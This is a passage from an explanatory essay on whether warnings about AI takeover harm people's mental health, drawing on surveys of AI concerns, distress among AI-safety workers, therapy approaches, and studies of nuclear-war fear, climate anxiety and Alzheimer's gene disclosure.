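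| 7 | Giving AI more and more control | 15 | Relationships with AI |
| 8 | Ideological bias | 16 | AI itself suffering |

Superintelligence, which the study defined as gaining the power to shape civilisation, came thirteenth, but its average was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), like that of every item except AI suffering. The concerns in the middle of the list scored so close together that their order could change in another sample. A safer conclusion is that people were clearly more concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control than about superintelligence.

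Participants were also more concerned for society than for themselves. When asked about society, 55% chose one of the two highest answers, compared with 35% when asked about their own lives. Of all participants, 43% were more concerned for society, 2.4% were more concerned for themselves, and 54% gave the same answer to both questions.

This gap is weak evidence about whether people fear takeover. Human extinction would kill Dana along with everyone else, so if she expected it soon, she should be as alarmed for herself as for society. People who are far more concerned about society are probably thinking of dangers they expect to harm mostly others, such as a deepfake that fools less careful voters. But someone could also give the same high answer to both questions because she fears for her job.

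People who were very concerned about one of the 16 issues, such as plagiarism, were usually more concerned than average about the others, including superintelligence. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, and people's general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. This makes it harder to study how worry about takeover affects wellbeing. If people who fear superintelligence turned out to be more depressed, their depression might have little to do with superintelligence, because they also tend to be more concerned about scams, bias and nearly everything else on the list.

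Age, education, income, politics, religion and several other traits together explained only 8% of the differences in overall concern. Women were slightly more concerned than men, and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned than those who didn't. Spirituality correlated at 0.20 with concern about superintelligence, explaining 4% of the variance.

How much people said they knew about AI made no measurable difference, but Jo cites a study in which people who understood AI better had less AI anxiety. Both results can be right, because scales of AI anxiety include the fear of being unable to learn how AI works. Learning how it works reduces that fear, but may not change a person's opinion about deepfakes or superintelligence.

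### Did reading about the dangers make people more concerned?

In a small experiment within the same study, Clearer Thinking randomly assigned 200 participants to see a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other 203 to see the same sentence plus a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence gave most of the usual argument that AI could take over, and closed with the possible end of all life on Earth.

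The people who read the longer texts were only 0.14 points more concerned on the 0-to-4 scale, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Because people were randomly assigned a version, the two groups should have been about equally neurotic, lonely and interested in AI, which makes this better evidence about cause than any correlation.

The study is still a weak test of the claim that warnings hurt people, partly because the researchers never asked about distress. The 0.14 difference is in average concern across all 16 items, so it could hide a larger effect on concern about superintelligence. Both groups also read at least a sentence about every danger, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. Most participants had already heard a lot about AI, since 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge of it.

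The researchers asked everyone about their general concern again after all 16 items, to see whether the study had changed it. A rise would have suggested that a long list of dangers makes people uneasy, at least for a few minutes. Travis M. doesn't report how those answers changed. His only evidence for concluding that more detail leaves concern about the same is the comparison between short and long texts.

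### The size of study it would take

Alkhalifah and colleagues, Guingrich and Graziano, and the Clearer Thinking team did not follow people's distress over time or test whether a takeover warning increased it. Hoes and Gilardi came close with their headline experiments, but they asked readers what harms AI might do, not how they felt. Newport's claim about tens of millions of people therefore remains a guess, as does the more comforting view that nearly everyone is untroubled by the warnings.

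An experiment could help show whether warnings about AI takeover harm wellbeing. Researchers could give one group a realistic warning and another an equally long article about something dull, then ask both about mood and sleep the next day, after two weeks and after three months. The later answers would show whether any harm lasts, which a single survey can't do. The experiment would not measure the effect of hearing such warnings every week for years, and researchers would need to take care with people who have anxiety disorders, who may be the most likely to suffer.

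The study would also have to be large. The earlier calculation of the harm from distress assumed that warnings leave 2% of the people they reach in serious distress. If 10% of people are in serious distress at any time for other reasons, the warning would raise the share to 12%. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A study of 400 people would usually miss it, even though it would mean serious distress for two million of the 100 million people in that calculation.

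## Distress among people who work on AI risk, and what relieves it

People who work on AI risk read frightening forecasts as part of their job, and some write them. If repeated warnings about a takeover do serious harm, that harm should be easiest to find in this group. But these people chose the subject, have colleagues who take their fears seriously, and can spend their days working on the problem, so the public may react differently.

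### Greenberg's survey

Spencer Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. Greenberg founded Clearer Thinking, the website behind the study of sixteen concerns about AI. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him in June 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling large global problems. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people gave up partway. Rodriguez (2026) puts the total at about 80.

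Respondents chose the psychological difficulties they had met in their work from a list:

| Difficulty | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off after work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome, the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
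| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

The median respondent chose six. About half (52%) said the difficulties hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Most were struggling, but Greenberg found that very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression.

Greenberg did not report figures for each cause separately, so these are not figures for AI safety. Someone who spends her days watching footage of factory farms can feel guilty and exhausted for reasons unrelated to AI.

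The respondents also selected themselves. People who can't switch off after work have more reason to answer a questionnaire about work strain than colleagues who can. Suppose only 30% of people in these fields had trouble switching off, but they were five times as likely to respond as everyone else. Then 68% of respondents would report the trouble, the same share Greenberg found. The survey may also have missed people who had already burnt out and left the field, which would bias the results in the other direction. Even a random sample of 80 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The survey is good evidence that these difficulties exist and that many people have several at once, but poor evidence of how common they are.

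### The subject or the job?

The results started an argument online among people in and around the field. One commenter doubted that working on extinction risk is unusually harmful to mental health and, with a chatbot's help, compared the figures with surveys of young academics. In a survey of 7,600 postdocs by the journal Nature, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. A meta-analysis of nine studies found that 24% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms of depression. Young academics also work long hours, compete for status and don't know where their next job will come from. The commenter suspected that people in AI safety prefer to blame the subject of their work because that is more flattering than blaming short contracts.

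The 24% and Greenberg's 29% are only loosely comparable, because a clinically significant score on a depression questionnaire is a stricter test than choosing "depression or hopelessness" from a list.

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Academia is notorious for poor pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety has plenty of money. So if people in AI safety are as distressed as young academics, the commenter argued, there must be another cause, most likely the subject they work on.

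The first commenter replied that AI safety is less secure than it looks. One estimate put the field at about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, while people who run its training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. One programme recently accepted between 4% and 7% of applicants. The staff figure is probably too low, and the fellowship figure counts short placements over a year rather than jobs. Still, many people in the field spend years applying for the next temporary place, so the claim that they escape the insecurity of academia is doubtful.

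To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare AI safety fellows with machine-learning researchers whose contracts are as short and whose field is as competitive, but who work on something harmless, such as sorting photographs. If working conditions cause the distress, the two groups should be about equally distressed. Comparing AI safety staff in permanent posts with those on short fellowships would show how much job insecurity matters. Ideally, the researchers would start following people before they enter the field, because anxious people may be more drawn to AI safety.

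But they should not compare only people who work the same hours. People who believe their work might prevent extinction have a reason to work all weekend. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that the need is effectively unlimited, so "no amount of work registers as enough". If working on AI risk leads people to work long hours, and those hours cause burnout, comparing only people with equal hours would hide part of the harm.

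No one has made these comparisons yet, but Greenberg's list gives a small hint. Its most common difficulties would be familiar to young lawyers, while fear of death, the one most closely tied to extinction, came last.

### Six clients and a content writer

A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety has described six cases, with details changed so that nobody can recognise the clients:

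- An engineer at a company that fights ageing quits because he expects AI either to kill everyone or to stop ageing without his help. He wonders whether there is any point in exercising or flossing his teeth.
- An anxious woman can't find out whether humanity has one year left or five. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious.
- A scientist at an AI laboratory has let the subject take over his life. He lives far from others in the field, and his family doesn't understand.
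- A student works all the time until he burns out, then becomes depressed because he can no longer work.
- A graduate applies to one AI safety organisation after another, gets rejected by all of them, and sadly takes an ordinary job.
- A computer scientist finds the arguments for extinction convincing but doubts herself, because many leading researchers think people who believe them are weirdos.

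The job explains the student's and the graduate's troubles quite well, but not those of the engineer, who had work and gave it up, or the anxious woman. Altered case descriptions can't show how common each pattern is, but they make it unlikely that either explanation covers everyone.

People outside the field can follow a similar path. In 2023, a content writer with a degree in English tried ChatGPT and began to fear for her job. Her employer promised to keep relying on humans "for now". She read more, came across an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, and began to wonder whether AI would kill her. Then she found a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was far more pessimistic than Hinton.

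She spent a month looking for an article saying that most experts didn't expect anything so terrible, and didn't find one. Soon she was using every free moment to look up people's p(doom) and their guesses about when superintelligence would arrive, although she couldn't follow most of the technical arguments. She wrote that it was like getting diagnoses from about thirty different doctors. Her friends and family thought the whole thing was ridiculous. She found it hard to save money or look for a job she liked, because she thought she might not live to benefit.

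Like the mother in New Hampshire who couldn't stop thinking about AI, she was already prone to anxiety. She had worked herself up over other disasters, so it is hard to say how much of her distress the warnings caused.

### How worry keeps itself going

The content writer was searching for relief, and the searching made her worse. Jo describes the same pattern in people with AI anxiety, who repeatedly look up information to calm themselves and meet catastrophic news on the way. The people most at risk have a high *intolerance of uncertainty*, which means that they find not knowing hard to bear even when nothing bad is happening. For Dana, the cycle might run like this:

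1. She sees a headline and pictures her children dying.
2. She wants to know whether it will really happen, and nobody can tell her. Not knowing feels like being in danger.
3. She looks for an answer. She searches for a calmer expert, asks a friend, or asks a chatbot at two in the morning.
4. If the answer is comforting, she feels better for an hour, which makes her more likely to search the next time. If it is alarming, she has a new reason to search at once.
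5. Nothing terrible happens that week. She feels that keeping watch helped, so she keeps watching.

Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified of flying. The friend checks the weather constantly and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns from his safe flights only that flying is safe when he has checked the weather and found it perfect.

Fear of AI takeover is harder to unlearn than fear of flying. A passenger who expects a crash can see he was wrong when the plane lands, but there is no day when Dana can conclude that the danger from AI has passed.

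Checking can be mental, as much of it was for the mother in New Hampshire, whose obsessive-compulsive disorder made constant thinking feel safe. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, her therapist helped her break the cycle by reminding her that some things were beyond her control and that worrying about them would do no good.

### Why calling the fear irrational can fail

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice frightening thoughts, test them against the evidence, and change what they do in response. If Dana thinks a friend has stopped liking her because he hasn't answered a message, a therapist may ask her to list the evidence for and against this. She usually finds that he is often slow to reply, and feels better.

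Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this exercise is "really unhelpful" for people who work on existential risk. They have already spent years studying the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. A therapist who has considered it only briefly is unlikely to change their minds, and may lose their trust by trying. The therapist could also be wrong, because calling a fear of AI takeover irrational is a claim about AI, and training in psychotherapy doesn't make someone an expert on AI.

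Even convincing reassurance may bring only temporary relief. If a therapist persuades Dana that there will be no takeover, she feels better until the next resignation makes the news. Then she needs to be reassured again, and her weekly appointments become another way of checking.

Therapists still don't have to accept every thought a client has about AI. Jo advises clinicians to find out whether a patient's beliefs have become fixed and unrealistic. A man who is certain that a chatbot is controlling his neighbours may need urgent treatment. Clients can test many ordinary anxious thoughts too. If Dana believes she will miss something vital unless she looks at her phone tonight, she can find out by not looking. She may also have moved from "this could happen" to "this will happen", and Greenberg says that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident.

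Comparing AI risk with familiar risks can help some people keep it in proportion. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) lists an essay in which Justis asks what a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse should feel like. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1%, and of dying of cancer about 14%, yet people still have children and make plans. The comparison comforts only people who accept a figure near 2%, and it overlooks the fact that a car crash leaves most of the victim's family alive.

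### Living with an open question

Therapists can also work on how a client lives with the risk, without disputing its size. In acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), Dana would practise replacing "my children will die" with "I am having the thought that my children will die". The second sentence is true whatever happens with AI, and it makes it easier for her to notice the thought without acting on it. She would then ask herself what she wants to do with the evening even if the fear stays, and perhaps help her son with his homework.

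In this kind of therapy, people can accept a threat without giving up. Greenberg compares this to the attitude of a patient who will probably die within a year but has some chance of surviving with treatment. The patient can accept that death is likely and still go to every treatment, while a patient in denial may skip them.

CBT and ACT therefore interrupt the cycle at different points. ACT mainly changes how Dana responds to the picture in her mind and to uncertainty. CBT can correct the exaggerated parts of the thought, and its behavioural exercises reduce the checking so she can discover that the urge passes by itself. Jo also suggests that patients gradually use AI tools, starting with easy tasks such as summarising a document. That makes sense for someone who is afraid of using AI, but it would do little for Dana, because she can't learn anything about superintelligence from seeing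 a program summarise a letter safely.

Some people resist feeling better. Rodriguez admitted that constant fear seemed to her the correct response to such a large danger, and that she relied on it to make herself work. Greenberg answered with a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns, asking where she would set a dial that controlled how much fear she felt. Rodriguez said she would turn it down a long way, though not to zero. The question is useful because she could answer it without changing her estimate of the risk. Fear prepares the body for a short burst of action, and Greenberg argues that someone who wants to spend many years working to prevent a catastrophe needs rest as much as an Olympic athlete does.

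### How well tested the advice is

Jo reports no controlled trial of any treatment in people with AI anxiety, and calls for studies of which methods work. So nobody has shown that any particular treatment relieves fear of AI takeover. The better advice is based on research on other kinds of anxiety or depression, and the rest is untested.

| Advice | Grade | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| CBT | Borrowed | An established treatment for anxiety and depression |
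| ACT | Borrowed | Therapists already use it for other anxieties, and it doesn't require the feared event to be unlikely |
| Returning to enjoyable or meaningful activities before one feels like it | Borrowed | A proven treatment for depression, known as behavioural activation |
| Learning how AI works | Untested | People who understand AI better have less AI anxiety, but that is only a correlation |
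| Fixed limits on AI news | Untested | Follows from the way checking feeds worry |
| Starting to work on AI risk | Untested | Some of Greenberg's respondents said it helped them |
| Friends and interests outside the field | Untested | Greenberg's respondents recommended them |

Advice borrowed from the treatment of other anxieties deserves a fair amount of trust, because sleeplessness and constant checking are much the same whatever a person fears. The main reason for doubt is that those treatments often help people discover that the danger was smaller than they thought, and nobody can promise that people worried about AI will find the same.

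Respondents who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to name these as most helpful. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they help, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have felt somewhat better a few months later anyway.

The same caution applies to the respondents whose anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, because those whom the work made worse may have left before Greenberg could ask them. A couple of the respondents who improved complained that the survey had no option for saying that the work had helped their mental health. Besides, Dana can't easily become an alignment researcher, and the graduate in the therapist's account tried and failed. Behavioural activation is more practical for them because the activity can be unrelated to AI, such as choir practice.

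Jenny Matthews, one of the Minnesota therapists interviewed by CBS News, suggests calming down quickly by naming five things you can see, four you can feel, three you can hear, two you can smell and one you can taste. This may help someone through ten minutes of chest tightness, and she doesn't claim it does more than that. The Week cites a suggestion from Psychology Today that therapists help clients separate goals from values. For example, AI may make it pointless for a translator to aim to be the best in her city, but she can still value bringing people together. This distinction is more useful for fears about work than about extinction.

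Scammell and DivineMango collected advice that people worried about AI had written for one another, and much of it is contradictory. One writer argues that panic is a false alarm unless one's survival depends on acting within minutes. Yudkowsky thinks it is rational to feel sorrow at terrible things. Duncan Sabien suggests judging yourself by whether you did the best you could, not by whether humanity survives. Other pieces urge readers to take on heroic responsibility for the outcome. Scammell and DivineMango warn that this last kind of advice may motivate readers who feel helpless but overwhelm those who already feel overburdened. The same essay could easily have either effect, since 56% of Greenberg's respondents reported guilt and 29% reported hopelessness or depression.

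### Reading less and staying informed

Almost everyone who gives advice on AI anxiety tells people to read less about AI. Jo recommends choosing a few reliable sources, limiting the time spent on them, and not searching before bed or when already anxious. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. But if citizens should keep the final say over AI, they may need to keep reading about it.

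For most people the conflict is small. Dana can learn what she needs as a citizen in ten minutes, and little of it changes from day to day. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, a person who checks a worrying news story learns of no new danger. If he is right and Dana checks ten times a day, she learns of at most about two new dangers a week, and she could read about both on Sunday afternoon instead.

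The therapists' advice in the CBS report is harder to reconcile with people's role as citizens. Justin Matthews tells people to research AI out of interest but not out of fear. But a frightening claim by an Anthropic researcher is a good reason to find out whether it is true. It would be better to look it up once, at a time chosen in advance, and then stop. Jenny Matthews advises people to concentrate on what they can control until there is "more concrete, undeniable information". That may help them sleep, but it is a poor rule for voters, because if the warnings are right, undeniable evidence could come too late for a law to help.

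Reading less can also turn into avoidance. Jo warns that people who avoid information about AI altogether may come to feel even less able to cope with it. If Dana leaves the room whenever someone mentions AI, she is acting out of fear just as much as when she was searching all night. A limit is healthier when she sets times for reading the news and can still read it at those times.

One person who found AI safety "a bit crazymaking" proposed setting a reminder to call one's senator and representative every month or two, deleting Twitter, and otherwise not thinking about the subject much. Nobody has tested this either, but calling Congress puts more pressure on it than reading Twitter does.

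## What warnings about nuclear war, climate change and genetic disease did to people

Researchers have not yet followed people for years after a warning about AI takeover, but they have followed people who feared older dangers. Nuclear war is the closest match in scale because it could kill almost everyone, and, as with AI takeover, one person can do very little to prevent it. Young people hear gloomy forecasts about climate change for years, as they do about AI. Alzheimer's disease threatens one person at a time, so researchers can randomly choose who hears the bad news, which they can hardly do with a danger to everyone.

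### Living with a one-in-three chance

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, most of them surveys. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. Fiske concluded that the average person was in effect reporting about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. The median AI researcher now gives a much lower chance, 10%, of human extinction or disempowerment.

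Yet most of these people seldom worried about nuclear war. About 77% supported a freeze on both sides' weapons, but hardly any wrote to a politician, signed a petition or joined a group. Fiske compared the average American to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying but rarely thought about it and went on with her normal life. Some people called the friend brave, and others said she was denying reality.

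So people across a country can believe in a large risk of annihilation without most of them reporting much distress. This offers limited reassurance about the polls on AI. People may not admit to a telephone interviewer how frightened they are, and Fiske noted that nobody had yet interviewed a representative sample at length. Americans had also had almost forty years to get used to nuclear weapons.

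### Were frightened teenagers less well?

Researchers studied children's fear of nuclear war in the early 1960s, then rarely studied it again until the late 1970s. The best sampling came from Jerald Bachman's team, which surveyed 16,000 to 19,000 American high school seniors every spring. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reports that 7% of the boys worried often about nuclear war in 1976 and 31% did in 1982. By then, more than a third of boys and girls agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind within their lifetimes.

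As with AI, survey results depended heavily on the question. In Finland, 81% of 6,851 young people named war when asked for their three greatest fears. When researchers asked 356 Chicago students about the world's problems in general, only about a fifth mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy. A survey of over a thousand Toronto students gives a better measure of worry, because they reported how often they felt it. About 8% felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war almost every day, and 16% said they had sought advice about it at school.

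Some of the students who worried about nuclear war seemed to be doing better than other students. John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor gave 913 Californians aged 11 to 19 a list of 20 possible worries, to hide which one they were studying. Nuclear war ranked third, after a parent's death and bad grades. The students who worried most about it had higher self-esteem, had talked more with their parents about it and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war. In Toronto, students who feared nuclear war every day were younger and poorer than the others but felt they had more influence on politics, while those who reported no fear felt the most helpless.

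By contrast, Fiske cites a study in which people with more nuclear anxiety had lower self-esteem, used more drugs and felt less supported by others. Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger questioned 270 adolescents in the Midwest and found that those who felt most threatened by nuclear war were more pessimistic about their own futures (*The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war*, 1987).

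A later analysis of the yearly surveys, *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, suggests why these results conflict. It divides "nuclear anxiety" into two attitudes that were almost unrelated. Students with high *nuclear concern* were interested in government and believed that citizens could influence it. Students with high *nuclear despair* had low self-esteem, felt alienated from politics and showed various signs of poor mental health. A questionnaire that mixes the two attitudes could make worried teenagers look healthy or unhealthy, depending on which attitude most of its questions measure.

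If unhappy teenagers are more likely to expect nuclear war, that doesn't show that warnings cause despair, because an unhappy teenager may find annihilation easier to believe in. Studies of fear of AI could face the same problem. Beardslee wrote in 1986 that no study had shown that the nuclear threat caused serious mental illness in the young, but added that no serious large study had tried to find out.

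### The Finnish follow-up

Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) were the first to follow frightened teenagers over several years, in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*. Between December 1990 and 16 January 1991, just before the Persian Gulf War, they surveyed about 1,500 students at ten Finnish high schools on how often the students had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. In 1995, the researchers sent a second questionnaire, about strain, low mood, sleeplessness and similar problems, to the 47% who had agreed to be followed. They counted a score of 5 or more as a sign of a common mental disorder such as anxiety or depression.

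| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | Students | High score in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 63 (24%) |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 72 (32%) |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 59 (42%) |

General anxiousness could explain this pattern, so after checking many other traits and circumstances, Poikolainen and colleagues adjusted for it and for immature ways of coping, such as denial. The odds of a high score were still about twice as high for students with weekly fear as for those with none. For students who were afraid less often, the adjusted difference was small enough to be due to chance.

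This is the strongest evidence from these cases that fear of a catastrophe might do lasting harm. The fear came first, the follow-up was long, and 92% of the students who could be followed replied. The researchers also excluded anyone who had used mental health services by the end of 1991.

But some students may have been unwell in 1990 without seeing a professional, and a questionnaire can't fully measure how anxious a person is. Poikolainen and colleagues leave open whether the fear helped cause the later problems or was an early sign of vulnerability. A high score is also not a diagnosis. Even if weekly fear caused the whole gap between 24% and 42%, it would account for about 25 of the 194 high scores in the table.

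The study also measured fear rather than exposure to warnings. A quieter public debate would have helped these teenagers only if it had made them less afraid. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 prompted new studies, but they leave the same doubt. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) surveyed 3,091 adults three weeks after the invasion and found that probable depression was more common among those with greater fear of nuclear war. Because the survey measured both at the same time, the depression may have come first. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* reports a similar link among Czech students, whose fear was only weakly related to how often they followed news of the war.

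### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States and the misery of the people who survive it. About 100 million people watched. According to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), some psychiatrists advised beforehand against watching it alone, and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, kept the following day free for distraught viewers.

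The hotlines received few calls. "We anticipated a panic," one operator said, but people had reacted thoughtfully. The film upset some viewers badly. A few left the room during the attack, and a ten-year-old girl who seemed to be watching alone called a Washington station. Overpeck found that many news reports opened with people like these, even when they quoted just as many calm viewers further down. Reporters who write about AI anxiety may also be giving distressed people more prominence than calm ones.

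Surveys are a better guide than hotline calls, because people can be miserable without calling. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people at home two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. The second time, people thought more about nuclear war, rated their chances of surviving it lower and had less desire to survive it. They also felt less able to help prevent a war, although more of them intended to try.

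Many of these changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak took this as a sign that the weeks of publicity had a separate effect. That is plausible, but the United States and the Soviet Union were also arguing that month over new American missiles in West Germany. Because the publicity reached almost everyone in the country, researchers had no good comparison group. Anyone who tries to measure how the AI warnings of September 2026 affected Americans will have the same problem.

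Fiske reviewed the many other studies of the film and came to a similar view of its emotional effect. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that, after the film, people were gloomier about the prospects for food, shelter and medical care following a nuclear war. Some viewers were also more worried, especially those with less education. Fiske reports no change in how likely people thought a nuclear war was or in how much they felt they could do about it, but Schofield and Pavelchak found changes in both.

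The extra attention to nuclear war faded after several weeks. The emotional effect lasted at least a couple of weeks in one study Fiske cites. In a much smaller study, *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987), the average anxiety of 37 viewers rose from 41 just before watching to 55 just after, on a scale from 20 to 80. Three days later, though, the 19 people who returned their forms were back to about their starting level.

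These findings are compatible, because Daniel and colleagues asked how people felt at that moment. Someone can feel calm one evening and still worry about nuclear war more often than they did a month earlier. The small study also provides little evidence about people who took it badly, because nearly half of the sample never returned the last form, and one participant quit after writing "drained" on the questionnaire. In earlier research, students who watched a film about accidents in a woodworking shop became about as anxious as viewers of *The Day After*, so anxiety in the minutes after a film is evidently a poor measure of how much the subject matters to people.

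The film *The Day After* changed what people did only a little. Some telephoned anti-nuclear groups, mostly to ask for information. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes nationwide telephone surveys conducted before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast, and reports that the film did not transform opinions about nuclear arms. The only surprise was a small gain for President Reagan, whose arms policy the film's admirers mostly opposed. These findings don't show whether years of campaigning against nuclear weapons changed policy.

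Public fear had begun to subside before the film came out. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, points out that the feeling that nuclear war was close peaked in 1982. According to *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, students tended to decide over the years that war wasn't imminent, rather than become fatalistic. People may get used to warnings about AI in the same way, which would ease their worry but hurt campaigns that depend on their attention.

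Like the AI warnings, *The Day After* reached a huge audience with a picture of mass death. But it was one evening of fiction, its viewers knew beforehand what the film would show, and they had known about the danger since 1945. Dana's warning came from a researcher at an AI company and was about a danger she had barely heard of. Viewers' reactions to the film are therefore reassuring about a single frightening broadcast, but much less reassuring about repeated warnings from people with expert knowledge.

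### Climate anxiety

After decades of warnings about climate change, many young people say they are distressed. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives.

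The survey answers don't show how severe the harm was. If that 45% described serious distress, even a warning half as upsetting would be a public health disaster. Some respondents may also have blamed climate change for problems with other causes, since people are not very good at knowing why they sleep badly and the survey was about climate change. The young people most affected tended to live in poorer countries, where floods, storms and heat have already hurt people they know. Some of the reported harm was therefore a response to disasters rather than forecasts, and there have been no equivalent disasters from AI takeover yet.

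Ogunbode, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*, compared climate anxiety with a separate measure of wellbeing among 12,246 people in 32 countries. People with more climate anxiety had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of those countries. They did more for the environment in their own lives in 24 countries, and were more likely to take part in activism in only 12. Climate anxiety was thus linked more consistently to worse wellbeing than to action, especially activism. This study, too, measured people only once, so it can't show whether the anxiety worsened their wellbeing.

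An Australian study is more helpful because it followed the same children for eight years. Sciberras and Fernando (2022), in *Climate change-related worry among Australian adolescents*, tracked 2,244 children from age 10 or 11 to age 18 or 19. At the end, those whose worry had stayed high had more symptoms of depression than those whose worry had stayed moderate, but those whose worry had increased did not. Both the high and increasing groups paid more attention to news and politics than the moderate group.

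Learning about climate change probably wasn't what made teenagers depressed, because the ones who became more worried as they learned more did not suffer in the same way. It seems more likely that worry does harm when it is constant from childhood, or that children who are already prone to depression worry constantly. Either explanation would also fit the Finnish students, among whom only frequent fear was clearly linked to later problems. This is encouraging for people like Dana, who first heard of the danger as adults, though nobody can be sure that worry about AI will follow the same pattern.

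### Drawing lots for bad news

People who inherit at least one copy of ε4, a version of the gene *APOE*, are more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease late in life. When the REVEAL trials (Risk Evaluation and Education for Alzheimer's Disease) began, people who learned they carried ε4 could do almost nothing to protect themselves. Many doctors feared that telling healthy people would cause anguish for no medical benefit. Critics make a similar argument against warning the public about an AI takeover.

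*Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) tested how learning about a genetic risk affected 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with the disease. All of them received an estimate of their risk, but only a randomly chosen group also learned their gene result. Over the following year, the people who learned it were on average no more anxious or depressed than those who didn't, even if they carried ε4, the variant that raises the risk. Carriers who learned their result were more distressed about the test itself than people who learned they didn't have the variant. How anxious or depressed people were before the trial strongly predicted how they felt afterward.

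Random assignment makes this far better evidence than a survey, and the finding has held up fairly well. According to *CONNECT4 APOE*, disclosure generally did not cause clinically significant psychological harm across the REVEAL studies.

An average can still hide a minority who suffer. An older study of 76 people who learned their *APOE* result, which *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers* summarises, simply asked them how they felt about it:

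| Feeling after the result | 1 month | 4 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers of ε4 who felt depressed | 8 of 27 | 5 of 27 | 4 of 27 |
| Carriers who felt worried | 6 of 27 | 3 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Non-carriers who felt depressed or worried | 0 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 47 |
| Non-carriers who felt relieved | 36 of 49 | 30 of 49 | 34 of 47 |

Nearly a third of the carriers felt depressed at first, and half of those had recovered by ten months, if the same people answered yes each time. The researchers wrote their own questionnaire, and saying you feel depressed about a result is much milder than having depression. But a comparison of averages can miss reactions like those in the table. With only 162 people, the REVEAL trial would probably have missed even a doubling of serious distress from 10% to 20%, so it can't rule out the 2% that the earlier calculation assumed for warnings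 about AI.

The people in these trials were also unusually well protected. The second and third REVEAL trials excluded anyone who scored above 25 on a standard questionnaire for anxiety or above 26 on one for depression, according to *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information*. The woman in New Hampshire with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who couldn't stop thinking about AI, might well have been excluded. Participants had volunteered, and a trained person explained what their result meant. In the second trial, a short brochure worked about as well as extensive counselling, although a genetic counsellor still took the sample and gave the result.

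Learning about a genetic risk can do harm besides causing distress. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* describes research in which learning one's *APOE* result harmed both people's views of their own memory and their scores on memory tests. But carriers who knew their result were also more likely to plan to buy long-term care insurance, a way to prepare for a disease they couldn't prevent. Dana has no obvious similar way to prepare for human extinction.

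Dana got no screening, no counsellor and no choice about whether to hear the news. She is also warned again each time another researcher resigns, whereas a person learns their *APOE* result once and may find out that they are not a carrier. The trial is good evidence that stable people usually cope when they ask for grim news and someone takes the time to explain it, but it is weak evidence at best about people who come across such news alone.

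### Which beliefs go with wanting to act

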